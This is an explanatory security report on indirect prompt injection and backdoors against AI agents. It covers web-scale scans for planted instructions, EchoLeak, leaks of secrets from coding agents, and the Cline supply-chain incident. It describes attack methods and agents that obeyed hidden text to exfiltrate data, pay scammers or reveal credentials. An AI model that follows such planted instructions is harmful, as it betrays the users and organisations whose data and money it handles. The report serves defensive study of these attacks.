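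Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security firm Semgrep, planted a backdoor in an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download and alter. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, and TechNews (2026), in *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, report that it took about an hour and cost under $100. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. That behaviour can include running an attacker's code or stealing data, according to *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French account of the experiment.

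A backdoor changes the model itself, unlike a planted instruction, so filtering emails and web pages would miss it. The original maker has no flaw to patch either, because anyone can alter a downloaded copy and pass it on. An organisation can, however, check where its copy came from. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a later report from Microsoft, describes how poisoned training datasets, as well as poisoned models, can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

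A connector links an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude to another company's app. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* covers how often connectors change and doesn't describe any attacks. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of such changes, tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June. The nine minutes in the title is the average time between changes across all of them, and nearly two thirds didn't change during the period.

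The other 931 did, and users rarely got a notice or a new request for consent. Suppliers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Twenty-one connectors that could only read data gained tools that could create, edit or delete it. In early May, no connectors put their own instructions into the model's context beyond describing their tools. By the end of June, after ChatGPT introduced a field for such instructions, 283 did. One connector includes an instruction to send the supplier feedback when a tool gives bad results, and PromptArmor warns that this feedback could include sensitive data.

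Most of these changes were presumably ordinary product updates, so OpenAI and Anthropic had no single flaw to fix. But Invariant's attack wouldn't have stood out among them. If suppliers rewrite descriptions every week and nobody reviews the new wording, a security team that approved a connector in May won't know what text the connector adds to the agent's context in June.

### How the channels compare

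Planted text from any of these channels can outlast its source if the agent saves it to memory. The last column below shows how long the text usually lasts if it isn't saved.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Who sees the text | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and search results | Anyone, on their own pages; commenters and widget suppliers on other people's | Visitors, but only the part the browser displays | Until someone edits or removes it |
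| Email | Anyone with the address | The recipient, apart from hidden text | Until someone deletes the message |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone able to send one | The recipient, who may read only the title and time | Until someone deletes the event |
| Shared documents | The author and anyone with editing rights | Readers, apart from hidden text | As long as the file |
| Customer records and support tickets | Customers and strangers through forms; staff | Staff who open the record | Often years |
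| Code repositories and comments | Maintainers; in public projects, often anyone through comments and proposals | Developers who open that file or comment | Until someone removes it, and longer in copies |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier, even after approval | Rarely anyone at the organisation | As long as the tool stays connected |
| Stored memory | The agent, from anything it reads; sometimes other users | Only someone who inspects the memory | Across sessions, until someone deletes it |
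| Messages from other agents | The sending agent, and anyone whose text influenced it | Usually only someone who checks the logs | Usually one task |

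## Instructions aimed at AI found on the open web

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers. Instructions that other people have planted are harder to count, because researchers can't search strangers' mailboxes, calendars or customer records. But they can search public web pages, and two teams published the results of large searches in April 2026.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

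*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) used Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. The study processed about half of the October 2025 edition, which came to 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named web servers, each usually corresponding to one website).

The researchers searched Common Crawl for phrases because running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much. They collected typical wordings from earlier research, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in synonyms to make a list of 3,963 phrases. The search found 27,860 matches.

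A match alone is weak evidence of an attack, because a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore checked whether the matched texts were meant as instructions to a machine. They judged many matches in groups with the same wording and position, and accepted one technical category, explained below, without inspection. They confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. More than half of the matches were something else, such as articles about prompt injection.

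That works out at about 8 pages per million, or 11 hosts per million. A company whose agents opened 1,000 random pages a day would come across one of these pages about every four months. Real agents don't browse at random, though, and the rate varied by type of site. It was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites, but higher for job boards, shops and web hosting companies, even well-known ones.

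Khodayari and colleagues then added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, including ones that no web page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 cases on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. This total can't be turned into a rate because the researchers retrieved only results that matched their phrases.

Many of the texts are near copies of each other. Grouped by similar wording, they form 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all cases. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Four of the ten most common templates each appear on a single host, repeated across hundreds of its pages. The number of hosts is therefore a better guide than the number of cases to how many people have planted such instructions.

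A filter that recognised those 54 templates would catch nearly everything in the collection, but it would do little against an attacker who wrote something new. The collection also probably makes planted instructions look more alike than they are. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the texts are meant to replace the model's task outright, but many of the phrases they searched for were instructions of that kind.

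### Who wrote them

In Common Crawl, 80.6% of the cases came from the site's own operator. Another 17.6% were in material that other people publish through a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 1.8% were in comments and posts by ordinary users. An attack in a comment on an otherwise trustworthy site, like the earlier trade association example, is possible but rare in this data, with 220 cases on 81 hosts.

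Site operators may plant instructions for AI systems because it is an easy way to spoil the data that bots collect or to expose the bots. Companies use programs called scrapers to copy text from websites, often to train models on it, and other bots fill in forms or apply for jobs. Operators can publish a file asking bots to stay away, but bots can ignore it. To expose bots, an employer might add a line to a job advertisement asking any AI to include an odd phrase in the application, so that staff can spot applications that no person wrote.

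The table shows the purposes that Khodayari and colleagues identified across all three sources. Some texts have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Cases | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
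| Override the model's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class the first row as offensive, which is debatable. Many of those texts also fall under data protection, and an operator who tricks a scraper into recording random numbers may only be defending the site. The researchers themselves conclude that scrapers are the main targets and that most of the activity reflects a conflict between site owners and automated data collection.

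Cases that resemble an attack on an organisation are much rarer. Nine of the 13 attempts to steal data targeted only the model's standing instructions, and the other four targeted secrets such as API keys. The first row also includes 157 texts, on 24 hosts, written to make an agent run a command, such as one that deletes files or a database.

Defensive text can disrupt the work of a company the site's owner never had in mind. If the accounts agent looked up a supplier's address on a page written to confuse scrapers, it might return nonsense or stop before finishing. The clerk's task would then fail, even though nobody had attacked the manufacturer.

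### Where the text sits and how long it stays

About 70% of the cases are in parts of a page that browsers don't display. The figure rises to 87% when text that browsers display but people can't see, because it is too faint, too small or covered, is included.

Just over half of the cases are in HTTP headers, short lines that a server sends before the page for the visitor's software to read. The reviewers accepted these cases without inspection, reasonably assuming that ordinary headers have no use for such phrases. But an agent that receives only the text of a page never gets its headers, so many agents would encounter fewer planted instructions than the totals suggest.

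The researchers also checked older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction, so much of this text dates from 2024 or before, when few organisations had agents that could browse. The figure doesn't show how long planted instructions typically last, because the search only found those still online in October 2025. When the team revisited the pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in the ordinary body of a page were gone.

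### Whether models follow them

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different planted instructions at random, gave the pages containing them to 13 models, and asked each model for a summary. They supplied every page in four formats, for 5,200 trials in total, and read each response to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead.

| Format of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
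|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all formatting removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the page in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters, did worst, following 8.0% of the instructions in plain text. The other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. The two closed commercial models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed five instructions in 800 trials across all formats.

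The researchers attribute the difference between formats to clues in the source code that text was hidden, such as its colour or its position in a comment. Converting a page to plain text removes those clues, but developers have a reason to do it because it makes the page shorter and cheaper to process.

The figures for HTML and raw responses are low partly because many of those pages were too long for the model to process. Snapshots rarely caused this failure, so they make a fairer comparison with plain text, and models still followed fewer instructions in snapshots. Part of that gap could arise because a snapshot of what a browser shows may leave out some of the hidden text.

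The closed models pointed out the planted instruction in about a quarter of their trials, and small models in about 5%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

These percentages come from mostly crude texts not tailored to any particular model, so they are a poor guide to how often a capable attacker would succeed. Zhang and colleagues' purpose-built email, by contrast, succeeded in most of their test cases. The models in Khodayari and colleagues' trials also had no tools, so the trials couldn't measure how often an agent would go on to take a harmful action.

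### Google's scan

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a search of the same archive, but aimed at learning what real attackers were trying to achieve. Google's security researchers searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for phrases common in planted instructions. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious text by its purpose and whether it belonged to the page's subject, and people reviewed the results. Here too, most initial matches were educational material.

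Many of the remaining texts were pranks, such as instructions to change an assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context, which Google regards as benign. Others tried to get assistants to recommend their business over competitors, and at least one of these texts seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Another group tried to keep AI systems away. One site directed them to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to waste their time and computing power.

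Google counted two categories as malicious, data theft and destruction. It found few attempts at theft, and its example came from a site owner running an experiment. Several sites had instructions to delete the files on a user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

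The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google treats this as a sign of growing interest but did not publish the underlying counts. If the malicious category was about as large as the roughly 170 data theft and command cases that Khodayari and colleagues found, the increase would be around 50 cases, which a single operator with a large site could account for. Three months is also a short period for inferring a trend.

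Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It argues that attackers often gained little from redirecting agents when agents were unreliable, but that agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets. It adds that attackers can use their own agents to prepare attacks with little effort. This forecast is plausible, but the scan itself found mainly amateurs.

### Individual cases

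*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April 2026 report by Sewani for the security firm Forcepoint, describes ten live sites. Two had instructions to make a payment, one for $5,000 through PayPal and the other a donation. Three had instructions to reveal an API key, delete files or visit a site's administration page. The other five had instructions meant to make an AI system refuse to answer, produce irrelevant text or promote the site.

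Sewani treats all ten authors as attackers, which is probably wrong in some cases. A blog that asks AI systems to credit its author looks more like a joke and self-promotion than an attack. Another page's code labels the planted text as humour. Sewani suspects that this label is a disguise, but it may be accurate. The request for an API key mentions a "flag", the usual word for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so that page could be part of a puzzle.

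An advertisement for supposed military glasses is a clearer case of fraud. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page with 24 separate attempts to win approval from the AI systems that decide whether an advertisement may run. The page's author had a financial motive and put in real effort, unlike most people who planted the instructions found in the large searches. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad reviewer.

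In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two more scams. The first was a site posing as documentation for a piece of software. Its operator had filled the page with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help with that software would find it. Hidden text presented a $3 payment as a routine step towards getting a licence key. The page offered human visitors the same purchase, and the operator had linked ten code repositories to similar sites.

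The rate of 8 pages per million can understate the risk from this kind of scam, because a planted page may appear near the top of the results for the search the attacker is targeting.

Zscaler tested the site on its own agent, which had payment tools and no spending limit, using 26 different models. The agent made the payment with four of them, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models. No real money was at stake. This is a laboratory result for an agent with unusually loose controls, although Zscaler calls it "measurable real-world impact". The scammer's cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts this site asked for, so they may have come from earlier frauds.

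The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text presented the copy as the official site. Two of the 26 models accepted this claim, each under different conditions. None did when the tester also supplied the genuine DeBank site. At least in this simple case, an agent is evidently harder to deceive when it can check a claim against a source it already trusts.

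The firms' lists overlap, so adding them up would count some sites twice. The $5,000 payment request is in both Forcepoint's and Unit 42's reports, and a site selling running shoes is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. The firms also sell products that block such pages, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger.

Researchers disagree about what the repeated wording in these instructions means. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint's researchers thought that shared templates pointed to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition and still saw no evidence of coordination. People copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from each other, which could produce the same pattern.

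### Tools for sale to criminals

Criminal forums provide better evidence of organised interest. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this purpose. It draws on *Notes from Underground*, research that the email security firm Proofpoint published in late July. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) covered the same findings on 30 July, so the three sources amount to one piece of evidence.

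Proofpoint's researchers saw sellers on closed forums advertising programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. In one example, a calendar invitation contained instructions to upload data to the attacker and then delete the evidence. In another, a PDF looked like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contained an instruction to send spreadsheets to an outside address. A service that scans files with many antivirus products found nothing wrong with the PDF.

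These tools cover email and calendars, where researchers have given their most alarming demonstrations. A scan of public web pages would not detect attacks there. But an advertisement doesn't prove that a tool works or that anyone has bought it. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that agents would process the instruction in that PDF as its author intended.

Proofpoint also says that criminals still mainly target people, and suggests this is because phishing works well enough that they have little reason to change. If so, the small number of serious attacks found in the web searches may have more to do with what attackers currently find profitable than with how hard the attacks are to carry out. Such attacks could quickly become more profitable as more organisations give agents access to money and data.

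### What the searches miss

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, where Google says people have also seen planted instructions. Both teams searched for known phrases, so they would have missed instructions in unusual wording. Khodayari and colleagues would also have missed most instructions in languages other than English. They didn't examine images either. A site can also show its planted text only to visitors that look like AI agents and send the archive's crawler a harmless version.

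The largest gap in this evidence is email and private documents. An attacker who wanted the manufacturer's supplier prices would only need to send the clerk one message, so they would have no reason to publish instructions on the web and wait for the accounts agent to find them. The closest thing to a count for email is Microsoft's tally of companies trying to influence what assistants remember, but those attempts were commercial promotion, not theft.

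The instructions that are easiest to find use stock phrases, and most of them come from pranksters, marketers and annoyed site owners. Someone planning a theft would want to avoid those phrases, because a security filter may look for them too. The searches therefore reflect casual activity on the open web fairly well, but they are a poor way to estimate how many skilled attackers there are.

A search of web pages also cannot show whether any agent obeyed the instructions found there. None of these investigations identified an organisation that had lost money or data to a planted instruction. Finding such an organisation would require the logs of the agent that read the instruction.

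## What a redirected agent can do

None of the planted instructions that researchers found on the open web led to a known loss. The damage such an instruction could do depends mainly on the agent that reads it, because redirecting an agent doesn't extend its permissions. For example, an email can't make an accounts agent release a payment if the agent has no way to release one.

Permissions often give more access than they seem to, though. Many websites let anyone who can read a person's email reset that person's password. An agent that can read and forward the clerk's mail could therefore give an attacker access to the clerk's accounts on services that nobody connected to the agent. The attacker could then use those accounts directly. Security staff call this lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised account, machine or agent to others.

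### The lethal trifecta

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry stolen data

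The last item covers more than sending email. When a program loads a picture from an outside server, the request it sends can contain data. A link that the agent shows its user can also send data out if the user clicks it.

Willison worried most that people would combine the three without noticing. An employee might connect a mailbox tool from one supplier and a browsing tool from another, each reasonable on its own. A single tool can also combine all three. A connector for GitHub, where many developers keep their code, could read reports filed by strangers, read private code and publish proposed changes.

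Willison listed 17 cases in which researchers had found this kind of weakness in AI products between April 2023 and June 2025, including products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Slack. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data left the system. Those fixes left the model as easy to redirect as before, but stopped it from sending out what it had found. A company that combines tools from several suppliers can't count on the same kind of fix, because no single supplier controls every route through which data can leave.

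### Removing one element at a time

The accounts agent has all three parts of the trifecta. It can read the clerk's mailbox and the finance system, receive email from anyone, and send email to any address.

Suppose the manufacturer removes the agent's access to private data by giving it a separate mailbox for new supplier enquiries and disconnecting it from the finance system. A redirected agent would then have little to steal except other suppliers' enquiries and its own standing instructions. But it could still write to people as the manufacturer, and an attacker might use it to send suppliers a false notice or a link to a fake login page. The agent would also be much less useful, because it couldn't tell a supplier when an invoice was due for payment.

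If the manufacturer restores the agent's access to the data and removes the untrusted content instead, the agent reads only what colleagues have written. This removes most of the danger, unless an attacker takes over a colleague's account. Outside text can still reach the agent, because a colleague may forward a supplier's attachment, or a supplier may have filled in the notes field of an invoice record. The agent also can't do its job of answering suppliers' emails if it can't read them.

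The least disruptive change for this agent is to remove its ways of sending data outside the company. It could still read everything it reads now, but it would only write drafts for the clerk to send. It couldn't open web pages, and the window showing its answers wouldn't load external content. Stolen prices would then stay inside the company, unless the clerk sent a draft without reading it or the agent could write in a field that suppliers see through their portal. But a redirected agent could still delete messages, change records if its permissions allowed that, and mislead the clerk.

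An agent without the full trifecta can still do harm. Willison was describing how attackers steal data, but several other kinds of damage don't require anything to leave the company. Microsoft's 2026 guidance for coding agents uses a similar list of three abilities but widens the last to include making changes as well as communicating externally, so it also covers an agent that can make payments or delete files.

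### The kinds of harm

Security specialists usually divide damage into loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters what they shouldn't) and availability (someone stops others from using what they need). *Trust No AI* (2024) applies this division to prompt injection. Most published demonstrations concern confidentiality, perhaps because researchers can easily prove they have obtained a secret.

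In **exfiltration**, the attacker gets private data out of the organisation. The data may be valuable in itself, like a rival's prices, or it may give access to something else. A stolen API key can be worse than a stolen document, because the attacker can keep using it until someone revokes it.

**Messages in the organisation's name.** The accounts agent sends email from the clerk's real account, often as a reply in an existing conversation. Checks for forged senders would find nothing wrong, and a customer would have little reason to doubt the message. The resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration is one example. An attacker could also make an agent write to customers, a bank or the press.

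**Payments.** The scam pages that Zscaler found asked for small sums, and only a test agent is known to have paid. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* mentions a far larger case, where attackers altered a purchasing agent's memory so that it treated its approval limit as $500,000 instead of $10,000. It approved $5 million in fraudulent orders before anyone noticed. The article doesn't name the company or the investigators, so it is weak evidence that the fraud happened as described.

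The story does, however, show the risk of keeping a spending limit only as text in an agent's memory, where an attacker may be able to change it. A limit that the finance system enforces is part of the agent's permissions and holds whatever the agent has read.

**Deletion.** A redirected agent can delete data if it has permission to, and an agent that tidies an inbox already does. Backups make deletion easier to repair than theft, but deletion can hide another attack. In Willison's invented example, an email contains instructions for an assistant to forward its user's password reset messages and then remove them from the inbox, so the user never sees that someone requested a reset.

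**Changes to code.** A harmful change to code can reach everyone who later uses the software. Microsoft's researchers found a real attempt in a public copy of a large documentation project, where an AI agent handled requests from anyone and could propose changes to the files. Someone submitted what looked like an ordinary request, and the agent prepared a change that would have sent visitors' login sessions to the attacker. A person or an automatic process had to approve the change before it could affect anyone. Microsoft believes the person who submitted the request was using the copy to test attacks before reporting them or using them elsewhere. It reported no victims.

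**False summaries.** A redirected agent that can't change anything itself can still cause harm by misleading someone who can. Suppose a supplier's email gives new bank details, and a clerk asks the agent whether they match earlier correspondence. The agent could wrongly answer that they do, and the clerk would then make the payment. The company's records would show an authorised employee approving an invoice in the normal way, which makes this kind of harm difficult to detect or count.

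Researchers have shown parts of how a redirected agent can deceive its user. *Trust No AI* notes that attackers can use the links in an assistant's answer for phishing and scams, and two of the models that Zscaler tested accepted a fake cryptocurrency site as the official one. People may be less careful with such an answer than with an email from the attacker, because the answer comes from their own assistant.

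### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack that researchers demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw it exploited in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later published a detailed case study, *EchoLeak*.

The attacker needed only to send an employee one email. It had no effect until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about work and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The planted instruction then led Copilot to include private data in its answer in a form that made the program displaying the answer send the data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Any visible trace would have looked like a broken link or picture.

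Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click". The employee did not have to open the email, but the term can mislead because EchoLeak did depend on the employee using Copilot. That condition is easily met, since a company pays for Copilot so that employees will use it.

Each part of the trifecta was present. Copilot could read the messages and files that the employee could read, and anyone could give it text to read by sending an email. Copilot had no tool for sending email in this attack, but the data left through an automatic feature of the window that displayed its answers. A security team that looked only at Copilot's tools would have wrongly concluded that the third part, a way to send data out, was missing.

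Microsoft had given Copilot a filter meant to recognise planted instructions, removed outside links from its answers and restricted which outside addresses the window could contact. EchoLeak got past all three protections. An earlier attack on Copilot, which researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July, had also started with an email and collected data from the inbox. As *Trust No AI* describes it, the user still had to click a link before any data left. EchoLeak needed no click, so the user no longer had that chance to stop the attack.

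Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring and finished the fix on its own servers in May 2025. On 11 June it published an advisory under the number CVE-2025-32711, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of software flaws. In the advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft calls the flaw "fully mitigated", tells customers they don't need to do anything and answers "No" to whether anyone had exploited it.

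Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it high, at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). According to both assessments, an attacker needed no account and no action from the user.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in their study's subtitle. The product was real and widely used, but they report no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, and no customer is known to have lost data.

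That is reassuring, but it does not prove that no attack happened. Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records, but customers would have had trouble checking for themselves. A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, used a crafted email to take data from a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so an organisation monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no known victims.

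The EchoLeak fix closed one route. Copilot still needs to read email from outsiders to be useful, although Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to exclude these messages from its context in some situations. Microsoft has since announced other flaws through which Copilot could disclose information, including one in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Another notice, *CVE-2026-42824*, describes a command injection flaw, the same broad category as EchoLeak. Customers had nothing to install in either case.

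### Coding agents that exposed secrets

Customers may have more to do when an agent runs in their own projects. GitHub Actions is a service that runs programs automatically when something happens in a code repository, such as a stranger reporting a fault or proposing a change. Developers now use it to run AI agents that review or sort these reports and proposals. The programs often have access to secrets, such as the API key used to pay for the model or an access token that allows changes to the project.

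In another demonstration, the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, found that text in titles and comments could make three such agents reveal their secrets. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

The secrets came out through GitHub itself, in places where the project normally published the agent's work, such as comments and logs. The attacker could read them there, so didn't need a server to receive them. With Anthropic's and Google's agents, posting the planted instruction could be enough to start the attack. With GitHub's agent, somebody on the project first had to assign it the task, but that person couldn't see the planted instruction.

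All three companies confirmed the findings and paid Guan's team a bounty for reporting them. The table combines details from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and Lyons's (2026) interview with Guan in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*.

| Company | Bounty | Response | Remaining weakness, according to Guan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Blocked one command and warned in the documentation that the agent should review only trusted proposals | The agent still has more tools than a review requires, and a reworded attack should work in principle |
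| Google | $1,337 | Added protective wording to the agent's standing instructions | The agent's tools are the same as before |
| GitHub | $500 | Classed the problem as a known limitation of the design | Several layers of protection can still fail because the agent has to read outside text |

The size of the bounties had little to do with how dangerous the flaws were rated. Anthropic paid the smallest bounty, although it rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Guan first reported it in October 2025, and Anthropic raised its rating from 9.3 after asking whether the attack could reach more sensitive data. GitHub at first called the report a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, but paid in March 2026. Guan hadn't fully tested Anthropic's fix, so the claim that a reworded attack would work is an expert's judgement rather than a test result.

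Lyons reported in April 2026 that none of the three companies had published a security advisory or requested a CVE number. Guan knew that some users were still running vulnerable versions and warned that they might never find out. Many projects stay on one version of a tool so that an unexpected update can't break anything or bring in harmful code. They rely on advisories to learn when they need to update.

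As The Next Web points out, vulnerability scanners won't report a flaw that has no CVE number, and a security team without an advisory has nothing to track. The warning in Anthropic's documentation helps people who are setting up the agent, but someone who set it up a year earlier has little reason to reread the documentation. If a key leaked, the project's staff might not suspect the agent, and might leave the stolen key in use.

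In the companies' defence, an advisory normally tells customers which version fixes the problem, and no version of these agents fixes prompt injection itself. The Next Web notes that the industry has no established way to disclose weaknesses that arise from a model's behaviour. But customers can reduce their exposure, for example by keeping strangers' proposals away from the agent, and they need to know that they should. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, published an advisory for EchoLeak even though customers did not need to act.

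A later disclosure by Microsoft was more useful because it included the version number of the fix, so users can check whether they have it. Microsoft's researchers found that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, a related agent, could also expose secrets when it read text from strangers. Anthropic had kept secrets away from the tool that runs commands, but not from the tool that reads files. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128. The researchers demonstrated the attack in a laboratory, but they had started the work after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories that used several companies' agents.

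OpenAI's own project for its coding agent Codex had a similar weakness. Worty and Madder (2026) demonstrated in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* how an instruction planted for the agent that labels incoming reports could start a chain of attacks aimed at the next version of Codex. An attacker who completed the chain could reach the developers who install Codex as well as OpenAI.

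### The attack on Cline

In a real attack in February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of another coding agent, Cline, and it reached users. The developers describe the attack in Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026).

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent on GitHub to sort incoming reports. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Its GitHub permissions only let it read the repository and write to reports. However, it shared some storage with the program that published new versions of Cline, and that program held the publishing credentials. An attacker who redirected the agent could use the shared storage to get those credentials.

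The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it privately on 1 January. Nobody at Cline dealt with the report until Khan made it public on 9 February. The developers then removed the agent within 30 minutes and started replacing their credentials, but they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

On 17 February, an outsider used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was that it also installed OpenClaw, the personal agent that Zhang and colleagues used in their memory tests. About eight hours later, the developers published a clean version and cancelled the token. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, because one person can download a package several times and automated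 systems download packages too.

The known harm was small. Cline's developers found no malicious code in the release and no sign that anyone had accessed users' data. They also describe OpenClaw as legitimate software that posed no security risk, but this understates the risk. OpenClaw is an agent that can have wide access to a computer, and a developer who doesn't know it is there can't decide what it should be allowed to read. The attacker could also have put far more harmful software in the same release.

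The attack on Cline's users is confirmed, and the attacker probably gained access through a planted instruction, though this isn't fully established. The post-mortem confirms that the agent was vulnerable and explains how an attacker could have used it to reach the credentials, but doesn't identify who took the token. LWN reports as fact that the attacker got the token by putting an instruction in the title of a report.

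Ordinary mistakes also contributed to the attack on 17 February, which would have failed if the developers had answered Khan's report in January or deleted the right token in February. The developers now compare their old setup to letting every GitHub user run commands on the machine. Since the attack, they have stopped using AI agents to handle reports, stopped using long-lived publishing tokens and started checking that cancelled credentials no longer work.

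### Other real incidents

Some attacks on AI coding tools don't involve planted instructions. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the tampering affected two versions for Windows and macOS, and that an Anthropic employee said the copies in Anthropic's own channels were safe. The harmful part was the software itself, so an agent that never followed outside instructions would have given no protection.

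The same article describes a separate case that did use a planted instruction. The company Forever Security found a text file in a Downloads folder with instructions meant to make Codex install a malicious package. Someone had evidently prepared it against a real coding agent, so it counts as an attempted attack, though not a confirmed theft.

Planted instructions can also come from a supplier the organisation already pays. In December 2026, a developer in China reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had returned text addressed to AI agents instead of normal answers. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained a request for the computer's login name, its public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The tool needed none of this to do what the developer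 had requested.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said the text was a security measure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. But the developer had also received it after a single request. The company promised to stop sending such measures as instructions to agents. There is no sign that any agent handed over the information, and the company hasn't said whether it received any.

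This was a real use of planted instructions by a company that said its purpose was defensive, but the developer's agent had no good way to distinguish it from a criminal attack. The text came from the genuine service over a secure connection, so checking the sender would have confirmed that Alibaba Cloud wrote it but given the agent no reason to obey it.

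## How often agents are redirected in tests

Real incidents can't show how often planted instructions redirect agents. Cline's developers know that an outsider took a publishing token, but nobody knows how many planted instructions other agents read and ignored that week. Testers plant every instruction themselves, so they can count the attacks that fail as well as those that succeed.

### How a test works

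A test needs a task, a planted instruction and a way to judge the result. For the accounts agent, the task could be to answer a supplier's question about an unpaid invoice. The tester adds an instruction to the supplier's email, meant to make the agent send a rival's prices to an outside address, and runs the agent in a simulated office with an invented mailbox and finance system. A short program then checks the simulated outbox. The attack counts as successful if the prices were sent, regardless of what the agent wrote to the clerk.

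The attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes ten attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in each, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

An agent that gives up at the first odd sentence may have a low redirection rate, but it will also often fail to do its job. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts how many user tasks an agent finishes, with and without an attack.

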